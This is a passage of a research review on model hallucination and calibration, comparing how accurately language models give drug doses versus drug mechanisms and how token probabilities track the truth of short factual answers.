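Kalai and colleagues also show that the minimum could not be much higher. A simple program could memorise every birthday it has seen and pick random dates for the others, while saying "I don't know" as often as the training text does. It would be calibrated and would be wrong about 20% of the time.

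A model can make these errors without being overconfident. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 0.3%, which is how often each date would be right. Any date it names will almost certainly be wrong, but the low token probabilities will show that it was guessing. The theorem therefore implies that base models make more errors about arbitrary facts, but not that their confidence tracks accuracy less well.

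People who see only the text get no such warning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

### Applying the bound to doses

Now suppose each question about a dose has one right answer and nine plausible wrong ones, and the singleton rate and number of examples are the same as before.

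| | Birthdays | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Wrong answers per question | 364 | 9 |
| 2 / min\|*E*\| | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | 0.180 | −0.037 |

An error rate can't be negative, so the bound doesn't constrain the error rate for these doses. The minimum would rise above zero only if each question had at least eleven wrong values.

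The reason is that the proof makes a large allowance when there are few wrong answers, not that doses are safe from error. If doses were as arbitrary as birthdays, the program that memorises and guesses would pick the right one of ten values in only a tenth of its guesses. It would give a wrong dose in about 18% of its responses, almost the same rate as for birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues have a second theorem for questions with few choices. If each question has exactly one valid response and *C* possible ones,

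err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt

where opt is the smallest share of the pile that the model could sort wrongly, whatever its settings and threshold. With ten choices, a model that missorts at least 10% of the pile must get at least 18% of its answers wrong. This version has no δ, so it does not depend on calibration. But it does not allow "I don't know" as a valid response, and it does not fit metformin, which has two right starting doses. Using it would also require an estimate of opt for doses.

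Real doses aren't fully arbitrary either. Tablets come in a few strengths, so 500 mg is a better guess than 510 mg. Drugs of the same class sometimes have similar doses. Some doses depend on body weight, so a model can calculate them from the amount per kilogram. These patterns raise *r* in Kalai and Vempala's proof and lower the minimum number of errors it guarantees.

Doses of common drugs also appear many times. Labels, textbooks and patient leaflets all repeat metformin's starting dose, which makes it more like a country's capital than a stranger's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses capitals as an example of facts with a singleton rate of zero, which models rarely get wrong. The dose of a rarely used drug for a child with kidney disease may well appear only once. Copies may count for less than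 they seem to, because developers often remove duplicates from training text, as Kalai and Vempala note, so ten websites with the same label could end up as one document.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models have often invented references, even though most references appear many times in training data because authors, publishers and indexes all advertise books and articles. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way a model stores its training data, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text. A model could get a dose wrong for the same reason, even if the dose appears on hundreds of pages, and the theorem would not have predicted the error.

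### A controlled test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether singletons lead to false output by varying how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, which listed an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A 50% rate at 100% singletons is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

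Miao and Kearns then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. In one test with 5,000 training statements, they gave extra weight to 312 of them, about 6%. In some cases this halved the share of false statements. The model became overconfident about the facts with extra weight and produced them more often, so it produced fewer combinations in which it had low confidence. When they gave every statement the same extra weight, the effect disappeared.

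The results for neural networks were less consistent. Miao and Kearns trained two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small by current standards, on made-up biographies with details such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced false statements by about 40% but worsened calibration. Late repetition increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most chatbots. Only early repetition helped those models, reducing false statements by 8% to 10%.

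This is stronger evidence for the link between singletons and false output than for the idea that miscalibration can reduce errors. It also shows that accuracy depends on how a model comes to state a fact. Miao and Kearns measured errors separately when the model wrote freely and when it completed a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Late repetition made the smaller T5 model's free writing more accurate, but its prompted answers stopped improving, while those of a normally trained model kept improving. A question about a dose is like a prompt to complete, and an explanation is closer to free writing, so a difference between the two may come partly from the format. The experiment can't show how large that difference would be for drugs, because the biographies contained no mechanisms and their names, dates and employers followed no medical patterns.

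### Base models and assistants

The singleton theorem gives a minimum error rate only for models with a small δ, which Kalai and colleagues expect base models to have. A model that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never give a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also states that false answers are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer.

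A model could correctly give every birthday in its training text and output "I don't know" for all others. If the singleton rate is 0.2, about 20% of new examples resembling the training text would contain a birthday absent from that text. The model assigns those dates zero probability, so its δ is about 0.2. This cancels the singleton rate, and the minimum error rate falls to zero.

This model is badly calibrated by the theorem's measure, δ, but a user would find its confidence perfectly reliable, because it states only true dates and states each one with high confidence. The results differ because δ compares the model's probabilities with how often responses occur in text, whereas the calibration tests in the previous section compare confidence with how often answers are true. Kalai and colleagues (2026) mean calibration as measured by δ when they write that a well-behaved assistant should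 be poorly calibrated, but post-training can also damage the calibration that those tests measure.

### Right answers without recall

Models are less likely to know facts that are rare in their training data (Mallen et al., 2023; Kandpal et al., 2023; both cited in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024). But a model can also get a fact right without having memorised it. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have memorised her birthplace or inferred it from her Swedish-sounding name.

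Saynova and colleagues collected examples of factual answers from three open models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, and sorted them by how the model probably reached them:

- Exact recall covers right, confident answers about well-known subjects, where the question contains no obvious clue.
- Heuristics covers confident answers that rest on a clue, such as the sound of a name. To rule out memory, Saynova and colleagues asked about invented people and things.
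- Guesswork covers answers of the right type, such as a city when the question asks for a birthplace, that the model gives without confidence.

An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. This measures agreement across wordings, and token probability might give different results.

Saynova and colleagues collected 8,352 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about subjects that do not exist. These answers show how easily a model can be confident with nothing to recall, but the count is not an error rate, because the researchers were looking for such cases. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that the same model completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as recall. About 510 of these answers probably relied on clues, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Both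 figures are uncertain, because a filter can show that a clue was available but not that the model used it, and because they judged obscurity by Wikipedia page views without checking the training data.

The models' internal activity gave a better indication of how they had reached an answer. Saynova and colleagues scrambled a model's internal representation of the subject, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. For exact recall, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. This pattern didn't appear when the model used heuristics or guessed. A small network was trained on such measurements to distinguish exact recall, heuristics, guesswork, and ordinary text with no fact to complete. It was correct 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

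A model can use many clues, such as a drug's name, to guess its dose. It might well answer "500 mg twice a day" for an invented drug whose name ends in "-formin", however the question was worded. The same shortcut gives the right dose for metformin and for any other drug that follows the pattern of its class, but it gives a confident error for a drug that departs from that pattern. If recalled and inferred doses have the same confidence but differ in accuracy, there is grouping loss among doses even without comparing them with mechanisms.

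### Are explanations systematic?

Explanations are probably more systematic than doses. Textbooks, reviews and leaflets explain how common drugs work in many different wordings, so few of the main claims should appear only once in the training data. The steps of a mechanism also depend on shared principles. A model that has learned what complex I does can infer that blocking it leaves a cell short of energy, even if it has never read this about metformin.

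But general principles can't tell a model that metformin blocks complex I and not some other enzyme, or what concentration that takes. It has to memorise these details, just as it has to memorise a dose. Most explanations are a mixture of arbitrary names and numbers with inferences that connect them, and answers about doses can be mixtures too:

| Claim | What a model needs to get it right |
|---|---|
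| The starting dose of metformin is 500 mg twice a day | Memory, though tablet strengths narrow the choice |
| At 10 mg per kg, a child who weighs 20 kg needs 200 mg | Arithmetic |
| Metformin inhibits complex I | Memory |
| Inhibiting complex I leaves a cell short of energy | Knowing what complex I does, and an inference |

The distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts therefore applies better to single claims than to whole answers. An explanation that names five enzymes could contain more arbitrary facts than an answer that gives a dose.

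A model can also get a systematic claim wrong if it hasn't learned the rule behind it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The rule for counting letters is simple, but the model processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A model may have similar trouble explaining a mechanism if it has learned each step but can't combine them correctly.

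The length of an answer also affects its measured error rate. For open-ended answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, although they say it would be natural to consider how many it contains. If an explanation made ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, it would be free of errors only about 60% of the time. Real claims aren't independent, and Kalai and Vempala think that having several facts in one document may make a model less likely to state false ones. An explanation can therefore have a higher error rate than a single fact, such as a dose, if we mark the whole answer, and a lower one if we mark each claim.

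Both theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, which is a poor assumption for disputed mechanisms. Base models can repeat errors from their training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when that text is imperfect. If most of the text says that metformin works by blocking complex I in the liver, a model will easily memorise this claim and may state it with high confidence, even if Sebo and colleagues are right to reject it.

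## How often models err on numbers and on mechanisms

*Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models get doses wrong more often than mechanisms. The team built ChiDrug, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese, from official drug leaflets. It has 651 questions about dosage and 773 about mechanisms. For the antibiotic azithromycin, one question asks for the single dose that treats chlamydia in adults, and another asks which part of the bacterial ribosome the drug blocks.

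| Share correct | Dosage, all drugs | Mechanism, all drugs | Dosage, 282 common drugs | Mechanism, 282 common drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 92.1% | 67.0% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 89.9% | 67.1% | 93.5% |
| GLM-4 | 71.3% | 94.2% | 74.1% | 94.0% |
| XiaoYi | 81.1% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 92.2% |

All eight commercial models in the main test scored at least 89% on mechanisms, while their dosage scores ranged from 55% to 81%. GPT-4o got about one in three dosage questions wrong, compared with one in thirteen mechanism questions. If it had given every answer a confidence of 80%, it would have been overconfident by 14 points on dosage and underconfident by 12 on mechanisms. Reasoning models also did worse on dosage. OpenAI's o1 scored 56.7% on dosage and 92.9% on mechanisms, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.8% and 92.0%.

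These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A language model from iFlytek, which makes XiaoYi and employs Wu and colleagues, wrote the questions. Three other models and ten doctors checked them, but some errors probably remain. One sample question asks how to take a cold remedy, and the only answer marked correct is two sachets three times a day for adults. Another option, one sachet three times a day for children aged 6 to 14, also appears to match the leaflet. The sample mechanism question about the same remedy has a similar problem, so it isn't clear which of the two scores is affected more.

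### Numbers that are not doses

Models also did worse on numbers in a larger test, though few of those numbers were doses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, both models from 2024, on 24,542 multiple-choice questions, which they generated from a database of findings in more than 50,000 medical studies.

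The numerical questions ask which range a statistic falls in. In the full collection the test questions came from, 70% of all questions are about sensitivity, the share of people with a disorder who have a given symptom or test result. The semantic questions list up to six items, such as symptoms, and ask which are most common in a disorder. They don't ask for an explanation, and answering them also takes some knowledge of frequencies.

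Every question included the option "I do not know", and Avnat and colleagues left those responses out when they calculated accuracy. The last row of each pair below puts them back in:

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic questions answered | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Correct, of those answered | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Correct, of all asked | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| Numerical questions answered | 63.7% | 96.4% |
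| Correct, of those answered | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct, of all asked | 39.0% | 54.7% |

Claude was more accurate than GPT-4 on the numerical questions it answered, but it gave fewer correct answers overall because it declined more than a third of the questions. The questions it declined were harder. GPT-4 was right on 59.5% of the questions that both models answered and 51.5% of those that only GPT-4 answered.

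Across areas of medicine, the share of questions a model answered had no statistically significant correlation with its accuracy (0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4). The analysis covered only areas with more than 200 questions, so it could have missed a moderate correlation.

Guessing also earns different scores on the two kinds of question. On a sample of 100 numerical questions, always choosing the most common range would have scored 47%, while GPT-4 averaged 56%, Claude 64%, and a group of two doctors and four medical students 82%. Semantic questions can have up to five correct answers and earn partial credit, so 68% on them isn't equivalent to 68% on the numerical ones. Kahun Medical, which built the database that supplied the answer key, funded the study and employs many of its authors.

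### Recalling a label and working out a dose

Newer models still get many details on drug labels wrong when they have to write the answer themselves. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from 700 US drug labels. In its closed-book test, a model gets the question but not the label. Some answers, such as the starting dose of the narcolepsy drug Wakix (8.9 mg once a day), come from one section of the label. Others combine two sections.

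| Closed-book accuracy | One section | Two sections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 45% |

Two-section questions ask for more facts rather than for explanations. One asks for two numbers, the peak blood level after 10 mg of the stimulant dextroamphetamine and the strength of the oral solution. The table therefore shows that models fail to recall many label facts, but it doesn't compare their accuracy on facts with their accuracy on mechanisms.

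The scores are probably too low as well. When Xiong and colleagues gave the models the exact passages containing the answers, accuracy on one-section questions rose only to about 80%. A language model marked the answers, and in a small check it accepted only 8 of the 12 one-section answers that human markers had accepted.

Models score much higher on easier questions about doses. In *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026) review 14 studies. In one of them, ChatGPT-4 answered 84% of 462 dosage questions correctly, judged against a standard medical textbook. The reviewers warn that the studies' results are hard to compare because they define accuracy in different ways.

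A model can get a drug's dose right and still apply it wrongly. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about whether someone could safely take a given amount of acetaminophen or ibuprofen. The correct answer was "yes", "no" or that the question lacked necessary information. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, and always answering "no" would have scored 50%. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day because the total stayed within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

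Approving a dose that breaks the rules is more dangerous than being too cautious, but accuracy counts both errors equally. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the test, scored 55%, but it approved only 15% of the doses that broke the rules. It correctly rejected 48% of them and must have called most of the others ambiguous.

Doses for patients with kidney failure are harder still, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave three such cases to six free chatbots in mid-2025 and compared the chatbots' antibiotic doses with their own consensus recommendations, based on the literature. Agreement ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5, reached 50%. When one person gave ChatGPT the same case three times, the highest daily dose was on average 469% higher than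 the lowest.

Some of these wrong doses came with largely sound reasoning. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 of its 18 answers, and the equations suited the question every time. In one case, Claude correctly calculated how fast a dialysis machine would clear an antibiotic from a 10 kg child, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day when the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg.

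None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer errors.

### Recalling a mechanism and reasoning with it

The high ChiDrug scores show that models can recognise a mechanism in a list. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) asked GPT-4o to write mechanisms out. They compared its answers with DrugMechDB, a database that describes each mechanism as a chain of links from a drug, through proteins and other parts of the body, to a disease.

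GPT-4o supplied a mechanism for 85% of 1,000 drug-disease pairs in which the drug treats the disease. It correctly supplied none for 98% of another 1,000 pairs, in which the drug was harmful or had no known connection to the disease. These figures don't measure whether the mechanisms were right. On average, 37% of the intermediate steps matched the database. Mohan and Karaletsos think GPT-4o mostly described the same mechanisms in other ways, since 90% of the links they could compare ran in a consistent direction. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the unmatched steps were true.

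They also tested counterfactuals, made-up changes to a mechanism that a model is unlikely to have read about. A question might state that one link in the chain no longer works in some patients, and ask whether the drug will still help them. Some changes affect a link that starts at the drug itself. In the metformin example, this would mean that metformin no longer blocks complex I. Other changes affect a link further along, so that blocking complex I would no longer leave the cell short of energy.

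| Share correct | Change at the drug | Change further along |
|---|---|---|
| o3, from memory | 83% | 59% |
| o3, with the mechanism in the prompt | 97% | 93% |
| o4-mini, from memory | 89% | 64% |
| o4-mini, with the mechanism in the prompt | 99% | 95% |

Since the models did so well when given the mechanism, most of their errors were probably in recalling it, not in reasoning about it. This fits the view that explanations contain arbitrary facts too. Deeper links in its causal chain are less obvious from the question, and a model that doesn't recall them can't work out what a change would do.

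Some of the errors come from the answer key. When a link further along the chain stopped working, the only answer the key accepted was that the drug would no longer help, and o3 gave it just 15% of the time. Models often answered that the drug would still partly work by another route, which was sometimes right because DrugMechDB doesn't include every mechanism. Accepting this answer raises o3's score to 85%. Mohan and Karaletsos place the true figure somewhere in between, since some of the answers that predicted a partial effect made no sense.

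### Small studies that point the other way

In some tests, models did at least as well on facts as on explanations. Shiferaw, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 six "what", six "why" and six "how" questions, each twice. Five investigators scored each answer out of 3. The "what" answers earned 27 of 36 possible points, the "why" answers 22 and the "how" answers 12.

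Four of the six "how" questions, though, asked how to dose a drug for a particular patient, and none asked how a drug works. In one answer, ChatGPT lowered a dose of the blood thinner warfarin when it should have raised it. The only two "what" answers that scored zero were about which epilepsy drugs need a different dose in kidney disease. The "why" questions are closest to explanations because they asked for the reasons behind a treatment. They scored 5 points below the "what" questions, but a single question could account for that difference.

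Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, gave four chatbots 20 published patient cases. They asked each chatbot to set the doses, explain its choice of treatment, and explain how the disease and the drugs work. No chatbot's scores for doses and explanations differed significantly, but with only 20 cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

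In another 20 cases, which involved harmful drug interactions, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5 explained the mechanism better than they corrected the treatment. These cases support the ChiDrug result only loosely, because correcting the treatment could mean stopping a drug or giving an antidote as well as changing a dose.

A benchmark on kidney transplants appears to support more directly the claim that models err more on numbers than on mechanisms, but its data are unreliable. In *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, Kudaş (2026) ranks four models' answers about mechanisms above their answers about dosing. The models' correct answers by topic add up to 135, 133, 127 and 131, but the paper gives their totals as 137, 131, 128 and 130. It also describes two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, as "simulated".

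### Other explanations for the gap

ChiDrug is the best evidence that models know mechanisms better than doses, but part of the gap may come from its multiple-choice format. Someone who knows what kind of drug azithromycin is can rule out many wrong mechanisms without knowing the right one. Wrong doses are harder to rule out, because 1 g and 1.5 g both look reasonable. GPT-4o chose the right mechanism 92% of the time on ChiDrug, but matched only 37% of the intermediate steps when it had to write mechanisms itself. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that having options to choose from helps a great deal.

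Dosage questions may also involve facts that are rarer in training data. ChiDrug gives some evidence, because Wu and colleagues scored common drugs separately. On those drugs, the gap between dosage and mechanism scores shrank from 35 points to 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and stayed at 26 for GPT-4o. Rarity may explain some of Claude's errors, but it can't explain most of the gap unless the doses of common drugs are also rare in the training text. That is possible for doses that apply only to a certain age group or illness.

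Graders may also be stricter with numbers than with explanations. Hambrick and colleagues counted any difference in the total daily dose as a disagreement, even though experts often recommend a range. Agreement also depended on the reference. Claude's doses agreed with the literature 69% of the time, but with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, only 28% of the time.

The error rate for longer answers depends on how serious a fault has to be to count as an error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for 150 of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to patients' questions about lung and breathing problems. Four (2.7%) had a major factual error, but 53 (35%) fell short of the top mark for accuracy. If a comparison counts every wrong dose as an error but only major errors in explanations, explanations will seem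 far more reliable than doses.

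## The probability of a short factual answer

If a model assigned low probabilities to its wrong drug doses, a nurse could check the low-probability doses and trust the rest. A dose is only a few tokens long, but researchers calculate its probability in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

### Scoring "500 mg"

Suppose a model answers "500 mg" when asked for metformin's starting dose. It gave "500" a probability of 60% and then "mg" a probability of 95% (these probabilities are made up). The answer's score is 60% if we use only the first token, 57% if we multiply the two probabilities, and 75% if we take their geometric mean.

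Now suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time. It gives a probability of 64% to "5", 96% to the first "0", 98% to the second "0" and 95% to "mg".

| Score for "500 mg" | "500" is one token | Each digit is a token |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 60% | 64% |
| Product of all tokens | 57% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 75% | 87% |

The first digit's probability is a poor measure, because "5" could also begin 50 or 5,000. The probabilities of the three digits multiply to about 60%, so the product stays the same here. But the geometric mean rises by 12 points, even though the model is no more confident of the dose. Most of the uncertainty is about the first digit, and the two predictable digits after it raise the average.

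Splitting numbers can also change what a model learns. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) trained neural networks on clinical records from a London hospital and had them predict the numbers. The median error was 22% for a network that picked each number as a single unit from a fixed vocabulary, and 18% for one that built each number digit by digit. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the gap may not be the same size in today's models.

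The same dose can also be worded differently. The model might have given 4% to "0.5 g" and 8% to "one 500 mg tablet". Together with "500 mg", that makes 69% for the dose, but the answer it wrote still scores 57%. Measures of semantic confidence are meant to add up such wordings, though "one tablet" would be ambiguous because metformin also comes in 850 mg tablets. Extra words can also lower the score. If the model continues with "twice a day" at 60%, because it could also have written "twice daily", the product falls to 34%.

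Researchers can avoid most of this by fixing a list of candidates and dividing each one's probability by the total for the list. If the model gives 57% to "500 mg", 10% to "850 mg", 5% to "1000 mg" and 1% to "250 mg", the total is 73% and the normalised score of "500 mg" is 57/73, or 78%. If someone leaves "850 mg" off the list, that score rises to 90%. The normalised scores add up to 100% even if every dose on the list is wrong.

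### Evidence that the probability tracks truth

The strongest results come from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the prompt shows all the options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models from Anthropic this way. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including some chosen to mislead models. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

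Kadavath and colleagues think it is crucial that the model sees the options first. Otherwise its probability would be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", or "500 mg" and "0.5 g". But a model can choose the best option on a list without knowing whether it is true. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

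They also tested answers the model wrote itself. They put each answer back into a prompt, asked the model whether it was true or false, and read the probability of the token for "true". The wording of a dose matters less here, because the model is judging the answer rather than producing it. Without solved examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general.

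A year later, GPT-4 gave similarly good results on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared token probability with self-reported confidence on 2,522 licensing questions. They asked nine models for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, then looked up the probability of the letter. For all nine, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated number did. Five of the nine are shown here:

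| | Accuracy or AUROC | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Self-reported confidence | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The probabilities were too high, especially in the smaller models. Phi-3 Mini's adaptive calibration error was above 0.4, and GPT-4o's was below 0.1. GPT-4's typical answer letter had a probability that rounds to 100%. The threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones also rounds to 100%. It was right on 94% of answers above that threshold, compared with 57% of those below it. A doctor could use the threshold to decide which answers to check, but a probability of 99% would not mean that an answer had a 99% chance of being right.

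Bentegeac and colleagues also compared questions on basic science and mechanisms with questions on clinical knowledge. Token probability separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 for GPT-4o. This is close to a comparison between mechanisms and doses, but it is weak evidence because clinical knowledge covers much more than doses and the comparison doesn't measure calibration. The published figures also contain an error, since neither AUROC falls within its confidence interval (0.87 to 0.90 and 0.88 to 0.91).

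A letter is also easier to score than a written answer. Perplexity, which is based on every token in the response, separated right from wrong answers less well than the letter's probability alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B). The response included a fixed sentence and the stated confidence, and those tokens are weak evidence of whether the letter is right. When models write short answers freely, their probabilities can still rank the answers well but be poorly calibrated, as Xia and colleagues found for sequence probability on PopQA.

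### Facts with a fixed list of answers

For specific facts outside medicine, the most detailed test is by Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. They used 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, such as where a person died. For each fact they wrote one sentence per candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran"), computed the probability of each whole sentence and normalised over the list. They then compared several scores, including these:

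- Raw confidence is the normalised probability of the top candidate, or 78% in the metformin example.
- The margin is the gap between the top two candidates. There it is 78% minus 14%, or 64%.
- The paraphrase average repeats the test with five wordings of the sentence. It adds up the raw confidence from the wordings that selected the final answer, then divides by five. If four wordings chose "500 mg" at 78% and one chose "850 mg", the score would be 62%.

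Raw confidence was too high in most models. The margin was better calibrated, and the paraphrase average was usually the best of the three:

| Adaptive calibration error | Raw confidence | Margin | Paraphrase average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |

Part of the improvement occurs because the margin and the average both tend to lower scores that were too high. The margin can't exceed raw confidence, and the average counts every wording that disagrees as zero. The average also had the lowest Brier score for every model, which suggests that sensitivity to wording helps indicate whether an answer is true. But the paraphrase method can select a different answer than a single sentence does, so the Brier scores don't all refer to the same answers.

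Kissling and colleagues also tested length normalisation, which lowered the calibration error but made the models choose the wrong candidate more often. It pulls the candidates' scores closer together. If each sentence about metformin had ten tokens, taking the tenth root of its probability before normalising would reduce the score of "500 mg" from 78% to 30%. With this method, OPT 1.3B's confidence never exceeded 50%. Scores this low can produce a low calibration error if a model is usually wrong, but they make a model that is usually right look underconfident.

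Among models that predict the next token, longer lists of candidate answers also improved calibration. The improvement was large for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models improved less, and gained nothing further beyond 15 to 20 candidates. Many drugs have only a few plausible doses, so a test on doses might show more overconfidence for this reason alone. Kissling and colleagues warn that the calibration errors they measured are unlikely to carry over to practical settings, which usually have no list of answers.

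### What post-training rewards

Base models are trained in a way that favours calibration. Suppose that, given everything the model can tell from a question, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. If the model gives A a probability *p*, the average of the usual training loss is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. Now suppose that developers use reinforcement learning and reward the model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

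0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

which is highest when *p* is 1. The model earns the most by always choosing A, so training pushes its probability towards 100% even though A is wrong 30% of the time.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They started from three sizes of Qwen3, an open model that had already been through post-training. These are the results for the largest on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

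| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Trained on correct answers with the usual loss | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Trained with rewards for right answers | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but left most of its probabilities close to 1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the model trained on correct answers gave its letter directly, while the one trained with rewards wrote out its reasoning first.

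*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures the calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B using semantic confidence instead of the probability of a single wording. The base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, cite OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4 lost calibration after post-training. They extended that test to up to 20 open models from five developers, using four sets of questions that each called for a single-letter answer. Many of the post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were a notable exception, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

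Some of this loss of calibration can be reversed. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that would turn a probability of 99% into 86%. The correction works only if the probabilities still differ between right and wrong answers. They did in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, even for models whose answer letters nearly all had probabilities close to 100%.

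### When the reasoning has settled the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer may show only that it can copy the conclusion it has already written. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned comparison of token probability with self-reported confidence that ran into this problem.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) gave five open models maths problems with numerical answers and took the probability of the final number as the model's confidence. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, got 81.0% of the hardest set right, with a calibration error of 0.190. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, so its confidence must have been about 100% on every answer, right or wrong. The same was true on the two easier sets.

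Averaging over all the tokens, including the working, usually reduced the error. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.05. But on a harder version of the same problems, the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 35% and the error rose to 0.46. The average probably stayed near 80% on both sets, so it matched the model's accuracy on the easier problems partly by luck.

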